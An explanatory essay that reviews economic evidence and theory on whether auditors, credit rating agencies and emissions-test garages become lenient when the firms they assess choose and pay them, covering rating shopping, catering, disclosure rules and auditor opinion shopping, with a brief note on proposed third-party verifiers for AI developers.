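# Do certifiers lower their standards when firms can choose among them? Evidence from auditing, credit ratings and other certification markets

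## How certification markets work and what a race to the bottom would require

Certifiers are outside bodies that assess a firm or product and issue an opinion, rating, test result or certificate about it. Auditors do this for company accounts, rating agencies for bonds, laboratories for electrical goods, and garages for car exhausts. In many of these markets, the firm being assessed chooses among competing certifiers and pays the one it picks. Economists and regulators have long worried that certifiers will compete for these clients by being lenient. The feared result is usually called a race to the bottom, and whether it happens in a particular market is an empirical question.

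### Who chooses, who pays and who relies

Certificates exist because sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. A company's managers know how shaky its revenue is, while a shareholder sees only the accounts. Buyers who cannot tell sound goods from bad will pay only an average price. At that price the owners of the best goods withdraw, average quality and the price fall, and in the worst case trade stops. A certificate lets sellers of sound goods prove their quality.

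Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace voluntary certification in the United States back to the Chicago Board of Trade, which set up a grading system for wheat in 1848, and to a laboratory that fire insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee. They also give the textbook explanation for why firms disclose their quality voluntarily. The best firm gains by disclosing, which gives the next best firm the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm stays silent. This argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Often neither assumption holds, and governments sometimes require disclosure. US law, for example, has required public companies to file audited accounts every year since 1934.

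In a certification market, someone chooses the certifier, someone pays it, and someone relies on what it reports without being able to check it. In a company audit, the company chooses and pays the auditor, and investors rely on the opinion. For a bond rating, the issuer (the company or bank borrowing the money) chooses and pays the agency, and the people who buy the bond rely on the rating. In a vehicle emissions test, the owner chooses and pays a licensed garage, and the state relies on the result on behalf of the public.

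This arrangement, in which the assessed firm chooses and pays the certifier, is called client-pays, or issuer-pays in credit ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in third-party audit markets generally, the auditor is "chosen by, paid by, and reports to the audited firm". The certifier's financial incentive can also come from the client's other business rather than the fee. New York State fixes the price of an emissions test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot undercut one another. But most of them also repair cars, and Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, estimated that one customer's future service and repair business is worth thousands of dollars a year. That is far more than the test fee, so fixing the fee leaves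 garages with nearly the same incentive to please customers.

The question has become pressing for AI because several proposals would let developers hire their own verifiers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. A bill in the Ohio Legislature provides for similar licensed verifiers.

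### Shopping and catering

A client can get a flattering certificate in two ways, and the right response depends a good deal on which one occurred. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, distinguished the two for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), the bundles of loans and bonds that banks divided into layers of differing risk and sold in large quantities before the 2008 financial crisis.

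A firm shops when it seeks several assessments, or changes certifier, and uses the most favourable result. This can inflate ratings even when every certifier is honest. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond, each of them right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of one notch (one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A-minus). The average of the three ratings has no bias, but the highest will on average be about 0.85 of a notch too high. With five agencies, the highest will on average be nearly 1.2 notches too high. An investor who sees only the highest rating therefore gets an inflated one.

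In catering, a certifier relaxes its own standard to win or keep a client, so the opinion itself is wrong. A firm that has asked only one certifier can benefit from catering as much as one that has asked five.

The obvious remedy for shopping is to make firms disclose every rating they request. Investors can then allow for the ratings a firm chose not to publish, and Griffin and colleagues accept that shopping would then do little harm. Disclosure does very little about catering, because the agencies may have inflated all the ratings disclosed. To reduce catering, a regulator has to change what certifiers gain by pleasing clients or raise the odds that someone notices the inflation.

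European Union rules in force since 2013 do both. Issuers of structured securities must obtain and disclose at least two ratings, which makes it harder to suppress a bad one. Agencies must also send their ratings to a public platform, where outsiders can compare them and question why two agencies always agree. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,469 slices of European securities issued between 1998 and 2018. After the reforms, investors stopped demanding extra yield when agencies fully agreed, which suggests that they no longer suspected catering. Signs of shopping persisted, mostly where a security had few published ratings. Yields reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong, and the paper leaves open whether the rules or the shock of the crisis changed those beliefs. Still, signs of catering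 faded while signs of shopping persisted, which is hard to explain if the two are the same problem.

Catering usually starts when a client threatens to shop for another certifier, because a certifier has little reason to cater to a client who cannot go elsewhere. Griffin and colleagues cite Gary Witt, a former managing director at the rating agency Moody's, who told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that banks were quite willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal to get their way on a disputed point.

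### Three links in the claim

A race to the bottom is a fall in standards across a whole market because certifiers compete for clients who prefer leniency. For that to happen, three things have to be true:

1. Firms prefer lenient certifiers and can identify them.
2. Certifiers respond by relaxing their standards.
3. More competitors make this worse.

Motorists generally prefer lenient inspectors. Bennett and colleagues found that owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. But a firm with something good to sell may want a strict certifier, because a pass from a strict certifier is worth more. In the theoretical model of *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, greater accuracy attracts high-quality sellers and sometimes repels low-quality ones, so a certifier's standard partly determines who its clients are.

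A firm that wants a lenient certifier must also be able to find one. A motorist has only last year's result and word of mouth to go on. Investment banks before 2008 knew far more, because they sat in on the rating process and could pass one agency's preliminary view to another. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's, told the inquiry that he managed to refuse only one questionable deal, and that the banker then brought in another agency and got the two top ratings he wanted.

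Whether certifiers lower their standards depends on what they stand to lose. A lenient auditor or rating agency risks its licence, a lawsuit and its reputation, and if those losses are large and likely enough, it will give up the client instead. Dranove and Jin doubt that reputation is always enough to prevent leniency, since the public may need years to tell honest error from manipulation, and a certifier can keep profiting from its reputation in the meantime. It also matters who holds the certifier in high regard. A garage known for passing cars easily has an excellent reputation with the local drivers who use it, and the people who would object don't choose the garage.

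Leniency among certifiers does not show that competition caused it, because a certifier with no rivals can also be lenient if its clients could do without the certificate or if a lax inspection is cheaper to run. A new rival might lower standards by giving clients somewhere else to go, or raise them by giving investors or customers a stricter certificate to compare with the lax one. Dranove and Jin, reviewing the theory, call the role of competition ambiguous. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* argues that the effect depends on how sellers behave. A second certifier tends to discipline the first when each seller uses only one of them, but may make it more lenient when sellers collect several certificates. Competition may also be limited. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a legal and economic study of certifiers, reports that mature certification markets settle on a handful of providers,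 protected in part by switching costs. Clients who would find it expensive to leave put less pressure on a certifier to lower its standards.

This matters for policy because the links call for different remedies. If certifiers are lenient toward whoever pays them, regardless of how many rivals they have, capping the number of certifiers won't help, and the remedy is to change how they are paid. If more rivals make leniency worse, opening the market to newcomers, a standard remedy for complacent incumbents, will lower standards. Griffin and colleagues gave a similar warning about European plans to encourage competition among rating agencies.

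### What leniency is not

Two certifiers can reach different answers without either favouring the client. Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions that Moody's and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), used in their models for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the two agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying loans were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57.2%. These gaps followed from methods and criteria that each agency had fixed and published before it saw the deal. A firm can exploit such a gap by shopping, but the gap is evidence of catering only when an agency departs from its own method towards its competitor's more lenient result. Griffin and colleagues tested for this pattern. The case is less clear when an agency openly changes its method after losing business, because the new method might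 be better or might only attract more clients.

Certifiers can also charge less without being more lenient. Competition ought to push them to do the same work for less, and sometimes the cheaper test is also stricter. Starting in 2004, New York moved newer cars from a tailpipe test to one that reads the car's diagnostic computer. The newer test is quicker, cheaper and harder for inspectors to rig. A low price becomes suspicious when it doesn't cover the cost of the work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories, the going price of an audit was often below the cost of collecting the readings, so presumably some auditors never collected them.

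### Four ways to measure leniency

Leniency is the gap between what a certifier reported and what it would have reported if it had no client to please. Nobody observes what it would have reported, so researchers infer leniency in four main ways.

Researchers can wait for later outcomes, such as bond defaults, downgrades and restatements of accounts that an auditor had approved. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found that slices of structured securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had shopped for that rating. But they also blamed the crisis on statistical models that ignored how a bad economy makes many borrowers default at once. An agency that trusts a bad model in good faith can end up with the same downgrades as one that bends a good model for a client. Another drawback of using downgrades as a measure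 is that the agency itself decides when to issue them.

Restatements are probably the best available outcome measure for audits. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring audit quality*, used 141 enforcement releases and 153 class actions to list 45 specific failings that regulators and suing shareholders had alleged against auditors, then checked which popular measures of audit quality predicted them. Restatements consistently predicted all six of the most common failings. But a restatement reflects the client as well as the auditor. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, describe audit quality as "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the company's own reporting. A company with careful bookkeepers will seldom restate, even if its auditor is lax. Restatements also capture only the errors that someone discovers, so they miss lenient audits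 whose errors stay hidden.

A more direct method is the back-check, an independent repeat of some of a certifier's measurements. In Gujarat, technical agencies made unannounced visits to factories that auditors had recently visited and sampled the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Emissions vary from week to week, so a single mismatch proves little, and researchers need enough back-checks for the ordinary variation to average out. The method also requires something that an instrument can measure twice, whereas a second assessment of whether a borrower will still be solvent in ten years is only another opinion. Someone must also check the back-checkers, a problem that Dranove and Jin raise about policing certifiers generally.

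Where the law sets a numerical limit, researchers can look for results that bunch just inside it. Accurate readings from many factories should be spread fairly smoothly across the limit. If many fall just below it and very few just above, someone has probably been adjusting the figures. The audit reports in Gujarat showed this pattern. The pattern alone is ambiguous, because a factory that spends just enough on filters to comply will also have readings just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues could rule that out as the main explanation only because they also had back-checks, which showed that true emissions were typically higher than reported. The method also misses auditors who invent comfortably low numbers, because those numbers don't add to the bunching near the limit.

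Finally, a regulator can send in undercover customers. Bennett and colleagues cite a covert programme in Salt Lake City in 2001 which found nearly 10% of garages blatantly testing one car in place of another. Undercover tests let a regulator observe misconduct directly instead of inferring it from statistics. They tend to catch crude fraud, though, and may well miss favours, because the inspector is a stranger and a garage has most reason to indulge regular customers whose repair work it wants to keep. Estimates from test records in California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues also cite, suggest that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail pass by fraud. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Salt Lake City figure, which counts garages instead of cars, but a garage can fake a fair number of tests without doing it for a stranger. The method is mostly impractical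 outside markets like this one, because a regulator can't easily present a test case as complex as a multinational to an accounting firm for audit.

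## Seeking several ratings and publishing the best one

How far shopping inflates the ratings of honest certifiers depends on how many ratings a firm obtains and how widely the certifiers disagree.

### The best of several honest ratings

Suppose, as in the earlier example of three agencies rating one bond, that certifiers are right on average and make independent errors that follow a bell curve, now with standard deviation s. The same calculation gives the chance that at least one certifier will pass a product that is below or above the pass mark.

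| Ratings obtained | Average upward bias of the highest | Chance of a pass, product one s below the pass mark | Chance of a pass, product one s above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 29% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 40% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 58% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a product falls below the pass mark by one standard deviation of a certifier's error. A single certifier will pass it 16% of the time. If the firm can try three certifiers whose errors are independent, the chance that all three fail the product is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60%, so it gets certified about 40% of the time. The firm may not have to pay for all three, since it can stop at the first pass.

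The sound product gains much less, because it would probably have passed anyway. So a buyer learns less from a pass than before. If half the products lie one s above the mark and half one s below, 16% of those that pass a single test should have failed. That share rises to 29% when every firm can try three certifiers, and to 37% with five.

Certifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes because they read the same documents and use similar methods. If the errors of any two certifiers have a correlation of r, the biases in the table are multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of three ratings is 0.60s too high instead of 0.85s, and the substandard product passes 32% of the time instead of 40%. At a correlation of 1, shopping is pointless because every certifier gives the same rating. Correlation doesn't make any individual rating more accurate, however, so certifiers who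 agree may all be wrong.

### Why complicated products invite shopping

The bias grows in proportion to s, so issuers gain most from shopping when honest certifiers disagree most. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) based a theory of the pre-crisis ratings boom on this point. In their model, every agency issues an unbiased forecast, and issuers collect several and choose which to publish. The agencies mostly agree about a simple bond, so another opinion isn't worth its fee. Their forecasts for a complicated security vary more, and the highest may be well above the truth. Published ratings could therefore have drifted upward as banks sold more complicated products, even if no agency became less honest.

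Default rates are consistent with ratings shopping. Figures in the Review of Finance show that no A-rated municipal or sovereign bond defaulted between 1980 and 2010, while about 27% of A-rated slices of structured securities did. But bad rating models or agencies catering to issuers could have produced the same gap, so the comparison can't show how much of it came from shopping.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) point out in *Fear of Rejection?* that Skreta and Veldkamp also assume naive buyers, who take the published rating at face value. An economist will want to challenge this assumption, because professional bond investors know that issuers shop. They could mark down any bond that carries a single rating, and then shopping would fool nobody.

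### What happens when investors know

*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) shows how far that objection holds. The model has two honest agencies and fully rational investors, and at the start the issuer knows no more about its project than anyone else. The issuer buys a rating, looks at it, decides whether to buy a second, and then chooses what to publish.

The objection is fully correct if investors can see which ratings the issuer bought. They assume that any rating it withholds is bad, so it gains nothing by withholding one. This is the textbook argument for voluntary disclosure, and it works here because investors know that there is a rating to disclose. It fails if purchases are secret, because an issuer that publishes one rating may have bought only that one or may be hiding another.

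Sangiorgi and Spatt's illustrations use a project that costs 1 and returns 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Only 40% of projects are good, and each rating is right 90% of the time. When investors know that an issuer bought one rating and it was high, the project has a 14% chance of failing, and they will pay 1.71 for it. When purchases are secret, in one equilibrium issuers with a high first rating buy a second 68% of the time, publishing it if it is high and hiding it if it is low. A project with a single published high rating then fails 29% of the time, and investors, who work this out, pay only 1.43.

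So investors discount the rating, and on average they don't lose money. But bad projects still go ahead. When an issuer has one high rating and one low one, its project is worth 0.80 and costs 1, so nobody should carry it out. The issuer hides the low rating, sells for 1.43 and keeps the difference. This comes at the expense of issuers who really did stop at one rating, because they receive 1.43 for a project worth 1.71.

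To correct an individual rating properly, someone relying on it would need to know how many ratings the firm obtained, how widely certifiers disagree about this kind of product, and how strongly their errors are correlated. The number of ratings is usually the hardest to find out, because the firm keeps it secret. A buyer who sees identical certificates from a firm that sought one rating and a firm that sought five can only apply the same average discount to both.

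Agencies have little reason to end the secrecy themselves. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, each agency chooses whether to tell investors who has bought a rating. When the costs of rating are low enough, openness doesn't last, because the higher-cost agency does better by keeping its sales secret. It can then charge more, since a rating is worth more to an issuer that can hide it.

### Hidden rejections

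Farhi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about secrecy in markets where certifiers differ in strictness. In their model, certifiers make no errors. A strict one approves only high-quality products, while an easier one also approves mediocre ones. Their running example is academic journals. If a top journal rejects a paper, its authors try a lower-ranked journal, whose readers never see the rejection.

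When more sellers apply to the strict certifier first, a certificate from the easier one looks more like a sign of an earlier rejection. That stigma gives the remaining sellers a reason to try the strict certifier first too. Sometimes all of them would be better off going straight to the easier certifier, but each one prefers to take a chance on the strict one as long as a failure stays private. A strict certifier that published its rejections would lose applicants to one that didn't. In 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance test in the United States, began letting students choose which scores to send to colleges. The rival ACT had long allowed this, and Stanford's head of admissions publicly wondered whether market share was the reason for the change.

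The paper's most useful result for policy is that certifiers hide rejections because sellers choose the certifier, whether or not sellers also pay. A certifier that charged nothing and only wanted a large share of the market would hide them too. If that is right, having investors pay for certificates would not solve the problem as long as firms still pick the certifier.

In this model, forcing sellers to disclose rejections can leave buyers knowing less. It never hurts sellers as a group and sometimes helps them, because it makes gambling on the strict certifier less attractive. When rejections are secret and every seller tries the strict certifier first, the two certifiers together separate high-quality products from mediocre ones. Once rejections are public, sellers may all go straight to the easier certifier, and buyers learn only that every product met the lower standard. This result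 depends on certifiers never making mistakes. When ratings are noisy, as in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, disclosure helps because it stops firms from selecting the ratings that err in their favor.

### Evidence from corporate bonds

Researchers can't see the ratings that firms chose not to publish, so they need an indirect test. Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, measured whether each of the three main agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) had rated a firm's outstanding bonds more or less favourably than the other agencies had, and then looked at which agencies rated the firm's next bond. If firms don't shop for ratings, how favourably an agency rated the earlier bonds shouldn't affect whether it rates the next one.

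How generously an agency had rated a firm's earlier bonds did matter, mostly for new bonds with only one rating. In the study's Internet Appendix, the agency that had rated a firm's earlier bonds highest was 18 percentage points more likely to supply the single rating on a new bond than the agency that had rated them lowest. The gap was 11.5 points after allowing for changes in each agency's overall business from year to year. Among bonds with two ratings, it was about 3 points at most and could easily be due to chance. Most of the 11.5-point gap is between the harshest agency and those in the middle. Firms may therefore be avoiding a harsh agency more than seeking out a generous one, although the middle group also includes firms on which the agencies had agreed.

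Kronlund found that issuers also used timing, often delaying a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. S&P ratings that arrived after the sale were 0.06 to 0.31 of a notch lower, depending on what the comparison controlled for. These differences are small for a typical bond. Kronlund found the strongest signs of shopping among complex bonds that are harder to rate, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts.

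In the bond market, an agency's leaning towards a particular firm tends to last, whereas the best-of-n calculation assumes that errors are drawn anew each time. When an agency was the generous one in a given year, it had also been the generous one the year before in 76% to 81% of cases, depending on the agency. A firm with bonds outstanding therefore has a good idea which agency will rate it generously before it requests a rating, and it can shop without ever obtaining one that it needs to hide.

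Investors can read the same history and seem to use it. Kronlund found that bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, and that investors demanded higher yields to hold them. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* reports a similar discount where the issuer-paid rating was more positive than an investor-paid one. Some firms with favourable ratings responded by borrowing from better-informed lenders instead of selling bonds to the public. The objection about informed investors is therefore partly right for established corporate borrowers, but it is weaker for securities such as new CDOs, which have no earlier bonds for investors to compare.

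Investors don't appear to penalise bonds for having only one rating. In the appendix's sample of about 59,000 bonds, those with one rating were no more likely to default within five years than bonds with the same rating level from two or three agencies. Their yields at sale weren't significantly different either. Sangiorgi and Spatt's example implies a large gap, with failure rates of 29% for a single high rating and under 2% for two. Perhaps most single-rated corporate bonds have one rating for ordinary reasons, such as the small size of the issue, and only a minority of issuers are hiding a lower rating.

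Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, in *Tiebreaker Certification and Multiple Credit Ratings*, tested three explanations for why corporate issuers buy additional ratings: that the extra rating adds information, that issuers are shopping, and that issuers want help in meeting regulatory requirements. Their evidence supported only the regulatory explanation. Many institutions face rules that treat investment-grade bonds more favourably than junk bonds, and an extra rating can determine whether a bond counts as investment grade. This result conflicts less with Kronlund's finding than it seems to, because Kronlund's effect is concentrated among issuers choosing the only agency that investors will hear from, rather than those adding a rating to the ones they already publish.

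In structured securities the signs of shopping are larger but harder to interpret. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 press report that Moody's share of commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards, so issuers were willing to leave a strict agency. The downgrades of single-rated slices in *Credit Rating Crisis* are also consistent with shopping, but Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs with more ratings were more likely to default, which is the opposite of what shopping predicts. Leniency by the agencies could explain these conflicting results, and newer work such as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) treats shopping as a selection effect that researchers have to separate from leniency.

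### Charging up front

Before the crisis, a bank assembling a mortgage security could show it to S&P, Moody's and Fitch, learn what rating each was likely to give, and hire the most favourable. It paid only the agencies it hired. The magazine CFO called this a "free preview". In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three agencies to end it. According to the announcement, carried by Mondo Visione, the agencies would charge for their work whether or not the bank hired them. They would also disclose every deal submitted to them for initial review, so that investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency without hiring it.

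When agencies charge up front, a firm has to pay for each extra opinion, and an agency can give bad news without losing the whole fee. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that this reduces shopping but doesn't eliminate it, because a firm will still pay for another opinion when the possible gain is larger than the fee. In their numerical example, an issuer with one high rating would reliably stop there only if the fee for a second were about a fifth of the project's cost. The example isn't calibrated to real bonds, but actual rating fees are a much smaller share of a deal. The agreement also allowed agencies to charge a further fee when a rating was published, so they could still earn more from deals that went ahead.

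The agreement's effect is hard to judge. It covered only securities backed by non-prime mortgages and ran for 42 months, according to American Banker's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*, so it was due to lapse around the end of 2011. By the time it began, investors had mostly stopped buying new securities of this kind, which left little ratings shopping for it to prevent.

### Disclosing the ratings that firms did not use

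Disclosure addresses the source of the bias more directly, because it gives investors the information they are missing. In October 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring issuers to disclose the preliminary ratings they had received. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, didn't include the requirement, and the proposal became a lower priority. The SEC adopted other rating rules in 2014, but these require disclosure only once an issuer has decided to buy and publish a rating. *Preliminary Credit Ratings and Contact Disclosure* (Ronchetti, 2018) reports that the 2009 proposal was still not final in December 2017.

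The European Union went further in 2013, when it amended its regulation to require rating agencies to list on their websites every issuer or debt instrument submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer doesn't hire them. Investors can therefore see that an issuer approached an agency, but not what rating it received. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, this is enough to discourage issuers from hiding low ratings, because investors who know that a rating exists but can't see it assume the worst.

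The results so far look modest. Karimov and colleagues found signs of ratings shopping in European structured securities, and these signs persisted after the 2013 reforms. Their study didn't test the contact rule alone, but if the rule had worked as the theory predicts, the signs should have disappeared.

Firms and agencies can get around such a rule in several ways. Sangiorgi and Spatt note that the parties have some discretion over what counts as a rating and what is only a preliminary assessment. Farhi and colleagues cite the legal scholar John Coffee on agencies that sold consulting services. These agencies explained their model to a client and indicated the likely result before the client formally asked for a rating. The lasting differences that Kronlund found also mean that an established borrower can choose a friendly agency without a preview. Disclosing contacts then reveals nothing,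 because the firm never approached the agency that would have rated it lower.

Disclosure might also change what agencies say in private. In Ronchetti's model, a single agency gives a confidential preview, and an agency of doubtful skill worries about its reputation. When contacts are secret, a discouraging preview is safe for the agency, because the firm drops its project and investors never learn that the agency looked at it. When contacts are public, investors see the abandoned project and judge the agency by it. Discouraging previews then protect its reputation less, so it gives more encouraging ones and collects more fees. As a result, fewer good projects stop at the preview stage, but more bad ones get funded. Her companion paper with two competing agencies, *What if I knew you did it?* (2018), finds that disclosure makes no difference when information is expensive for agencies to acquire,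 and that it weakens the first agency's incentive to acquire information when doing so is cheap. These are theoretical results from simplified markets and not grounds for rejecting disclosure, but they suggest that regulators who publish contacts should also check whether previews become more generous.

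## Changing auditors to avoid an unfavourable opinion

A company normally has one auditor at a time and must publish what that auditor concludes, whereas a bond issuer can collect ratings from three agencies and publish the ones it likes. To get a different opinion, the company must dismiss its auditor and hire another, which accountants call opinion shopping. For nearly two decades, most American studies made the wrong comparison and concluded that opinion shopping didn't work.

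### What clients want to avoid

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, classified about 19,000 audit opinions on US companies from 1996 to 1998 and found that 87% were clean, with no added comment. About 6% expressed going-concern doubt, meaning that the auditor seriously doubted whether the company could stay in business for another year. Only 11 were qualified opinions, in which the auditor accepts the accounts except for some part of them, and 13 were disclaimers, in which the auditor has too little evidence to give an opinion.

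The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added another kind of unfavourable opinion. It requires auditors to report on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors before they reach the accounts. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, the company has a "material weakness", and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on its controls unless the company fixes the problem by the end of the year. The auditor reports a less serious fault, a "significant deficiency", only to management and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit). Competent auditors can disagree about how to classify a fault, so the client, like the issuer of a complicated bond, has a reason to seek a second view.

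Managers have good reason to avoid a going-concern warning, because it can lower the company's share price and credit rating and make it harder to raise money when the company most needs it.

### Why companies that switch still get bad opinions

Early studies compared the last opinion from the old auditor with the first from the new one. On average the new opinions were no more favourable, and the researchers concluded that shopping for opinions was futile.

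The probabilities in the next few paragraphs are invented to show what is wrong with that comparison. Suppose a struggling company received a going-concern warning last year. Its current auditor has an 80% chance of repeating the warning, and a new auditor would have a 55% chance of issuing one. If the company changes auditors, it will more likely than not get another warning, and comparing the two years will then show no improvement, even though the change cut the risk by 25 percentage points.

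Suppose a company had a clean opinion last year but has since lost its main customer. Its present auditor has a 50% chance of issuing a warning, and a new one has a 30% chance. If many companies in this position change auditors, 30% of them will go from a clean opinion to a warning. Changing auditors will look like a mistake, even though it reduced their chance of a warning.

Averages can also hide shopping when companies change auditors for different reasons:

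| Reason for dismissing the auditor (invented figures) | Companies | Bad opinions expected if all had kept their auditor | Bad opinions expected after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid a bad opinion | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) |
| Other reasons, such as a lower fee | 80 | 8 (10%) | 12 (15%) |
| All | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

The 20 companies that shopped for a favourable opinion cut their risk of an unfavourable one by a third. The other 80 hired slightly stricter auditors, and the overall rate of unfavourable opinions did not change.

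The right comparison is between the opinion a company received and the one it would have received that year if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. Nobody observes the second opinion, so researchers have to estimate it. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) was the first paper to do this with real data, using UK companies.

The first stage of the method fits a statistical model of audit opinions to companies that kept their auditor and companies that changed. The model predicts the opinion from last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new, and it allows for new auditors reacting differently to the same facts. For every company, it estimates P₀, the probability of an unfavourable opinion if the company keeps its auditor, and P₁, the probability if it changes. The second stage tests whether companies dismiss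 their auditors more often when P₀ − P₁ is larger.

A company can also shop for a clean opinion by keeping its present auditor, if that auditor is more likely to give one than a new auditor would be.

### What Lennox found

Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, summarise the UK finding that, from 1988 to 1994, companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to change auditors.

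Lennox then applied the same method to the United States, with 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. New auditors were harsher than incumbents on companies with a clean opinion the year before, but more lenient on companies with an unfavourable one. Companies with more to gain from a change were more likely to make it. Lennox's estimate implies that a company's chance of dismissing its auditor rose from the average of 4.3% to about 6.2% if a change would cut its risk of an unfavourable opinion by 10 percentage points.

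Lennox attributes 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, to shopping. Changing auditors lowered the predicted risk by 18 points on average in those cases, while it raised the risk by 1.7 points in the others. Across all the dismissals, the risk fell by less than 2 points on average, which explains why the earlier studies missed the shopping.

Lennox counts a dismissal as shopping whenever P₀ is greater than P₁, so the 17% figure includes any company that only wanted a cheaper audit but for which the model predicts a better opinion. The pattern across all companies and the timing of dismissals are better evidence than this figure. Dismissals in the shopping group came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. Later dismissals are consistent with shopping because a company trying to escape a bad opinion has to wait until it expects one, while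 a company that wants a lower fee can act at any time.

### Other reasons to change auditors

Companies often change auditors for ordinary reasons. Beattie and Fearnley (1995), in *The importance of audit firm characteristics and the drivers of auditor change*, surveyed 210 listed UK companies and found that two thirds had recently considered a change, with the audit fee among the main reasons. Lennox had no fee data for the US companies, but 163 of them gave a reason for dismissing their auditor in their public filings, most often the need for a lower fee. Leaving those companies out barely changed the result.

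Sometimes the auditor resigns, perhaps because the client has become too risky. Lennox excluded resignations from the sample, as did Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*. Newton and colleagues also allowed for poor fit between client and auditor, such as a small company with an auditor that mostly serves large ones.

Weak companies are a harder problem, because they change auditors more often and also get more bad opinions. Both studies control for profitability and other signs of financial trouble. But P₁ comes from companies that did change auditors, and no set of controls can rule out that these companies were already recovering in ways the accounts didn't yet show. If they were, the model would count their recovery as leniency by the new auditor.

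*An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching* offers an explanation of switching that doesn't assume anyone seeks leniency. Auditors bidding for a client know different things about it, and the winner may be the one that most underestimated the work. Clients that are expensive to audit are therefore the most likely to switch. They also pay less on average and get more favourable reports, because the audit is more likely to miss something.

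Companies that switch because a new auditor has underpriced the job should pay lower fees afterwards, so fees help to separate this motive from opinion shopping. Choi and colleagues found that, among 2,524 auditor changes in the United States from 2004 onwards, companies whose change fitted the shopping pattern paid their new auditors significantly more. This suggests that at least some of them were paying for a more agreeable auditor.

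### Clean opinions on internal controls

Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to opinions on internal controls, using 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011. Every company started with a Big Four auditor (one of the four largest accounting firms), and 322 of them dismissed it. Companies again tended to keep or dismiss their auditor depending on which choice lowered their risk of an adverse opinion. The effect was modest. Being able to cut that risk by 10 percentage points raises the chance of a dismissal from the average of 2.8% to about 3.5%.

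The timing was similar to what Lennox had found. On the paper's main measure, signs of shopping appeared among the 85 dismissals in the second half of the financial year but not among the 237 earlier ones. The evidence was also weaker for companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another. Much of the shopping may therefore consist of moves to smaller audit firms.

Newton and colleagues found more opinion shopping where auditors competed more closely. One of their measures of competition was the gap in market share between a company's auditor and its nearest rival in the same metropolitan area. On the main measure, they found shopping only in the more competitive half of these markets. This fits the idea that competition makes auditors more lenient, but dismissals are also more common in competitive markets, which makes any pattern among them easier to detect. A further test that let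 the effect vary with the degree of competition mostly supported the finding in the full sample, but gave little support among companies that stayed with the Big Four.

The number of material weaknesses that companies reported fell from 629 in the first year after the law took effect to 141 in 2011, and regulators wondered whether auditors had become more lenient. Opinion shopping probably didn't cause the fall, because Newton and colleagues found about as much of it in 2005–2007 as in 2008–2011. They did find it among companies that reported no material weakness in years when their accounts were wrong.

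One study found no sign that companies were shopping for auditors to avoid going-concern warnings. But its sample was mostly large, healthy companies, and fewer than 1% had received such a warning the year before, so there were few cases in which to detect shopping. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* (Choi and colleagues, 2019) later examined distressed companies and did find it.

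### Is the new auditor more lenient?

A company that expects a warning may sincerely think its auditor is too pessimistic, and it may be right. Lennox's method can't distinguish this company from one looking for a compliant auditor, since both change auditors when they expect a better opinion. Events after the change are better evidence of the company's motive.

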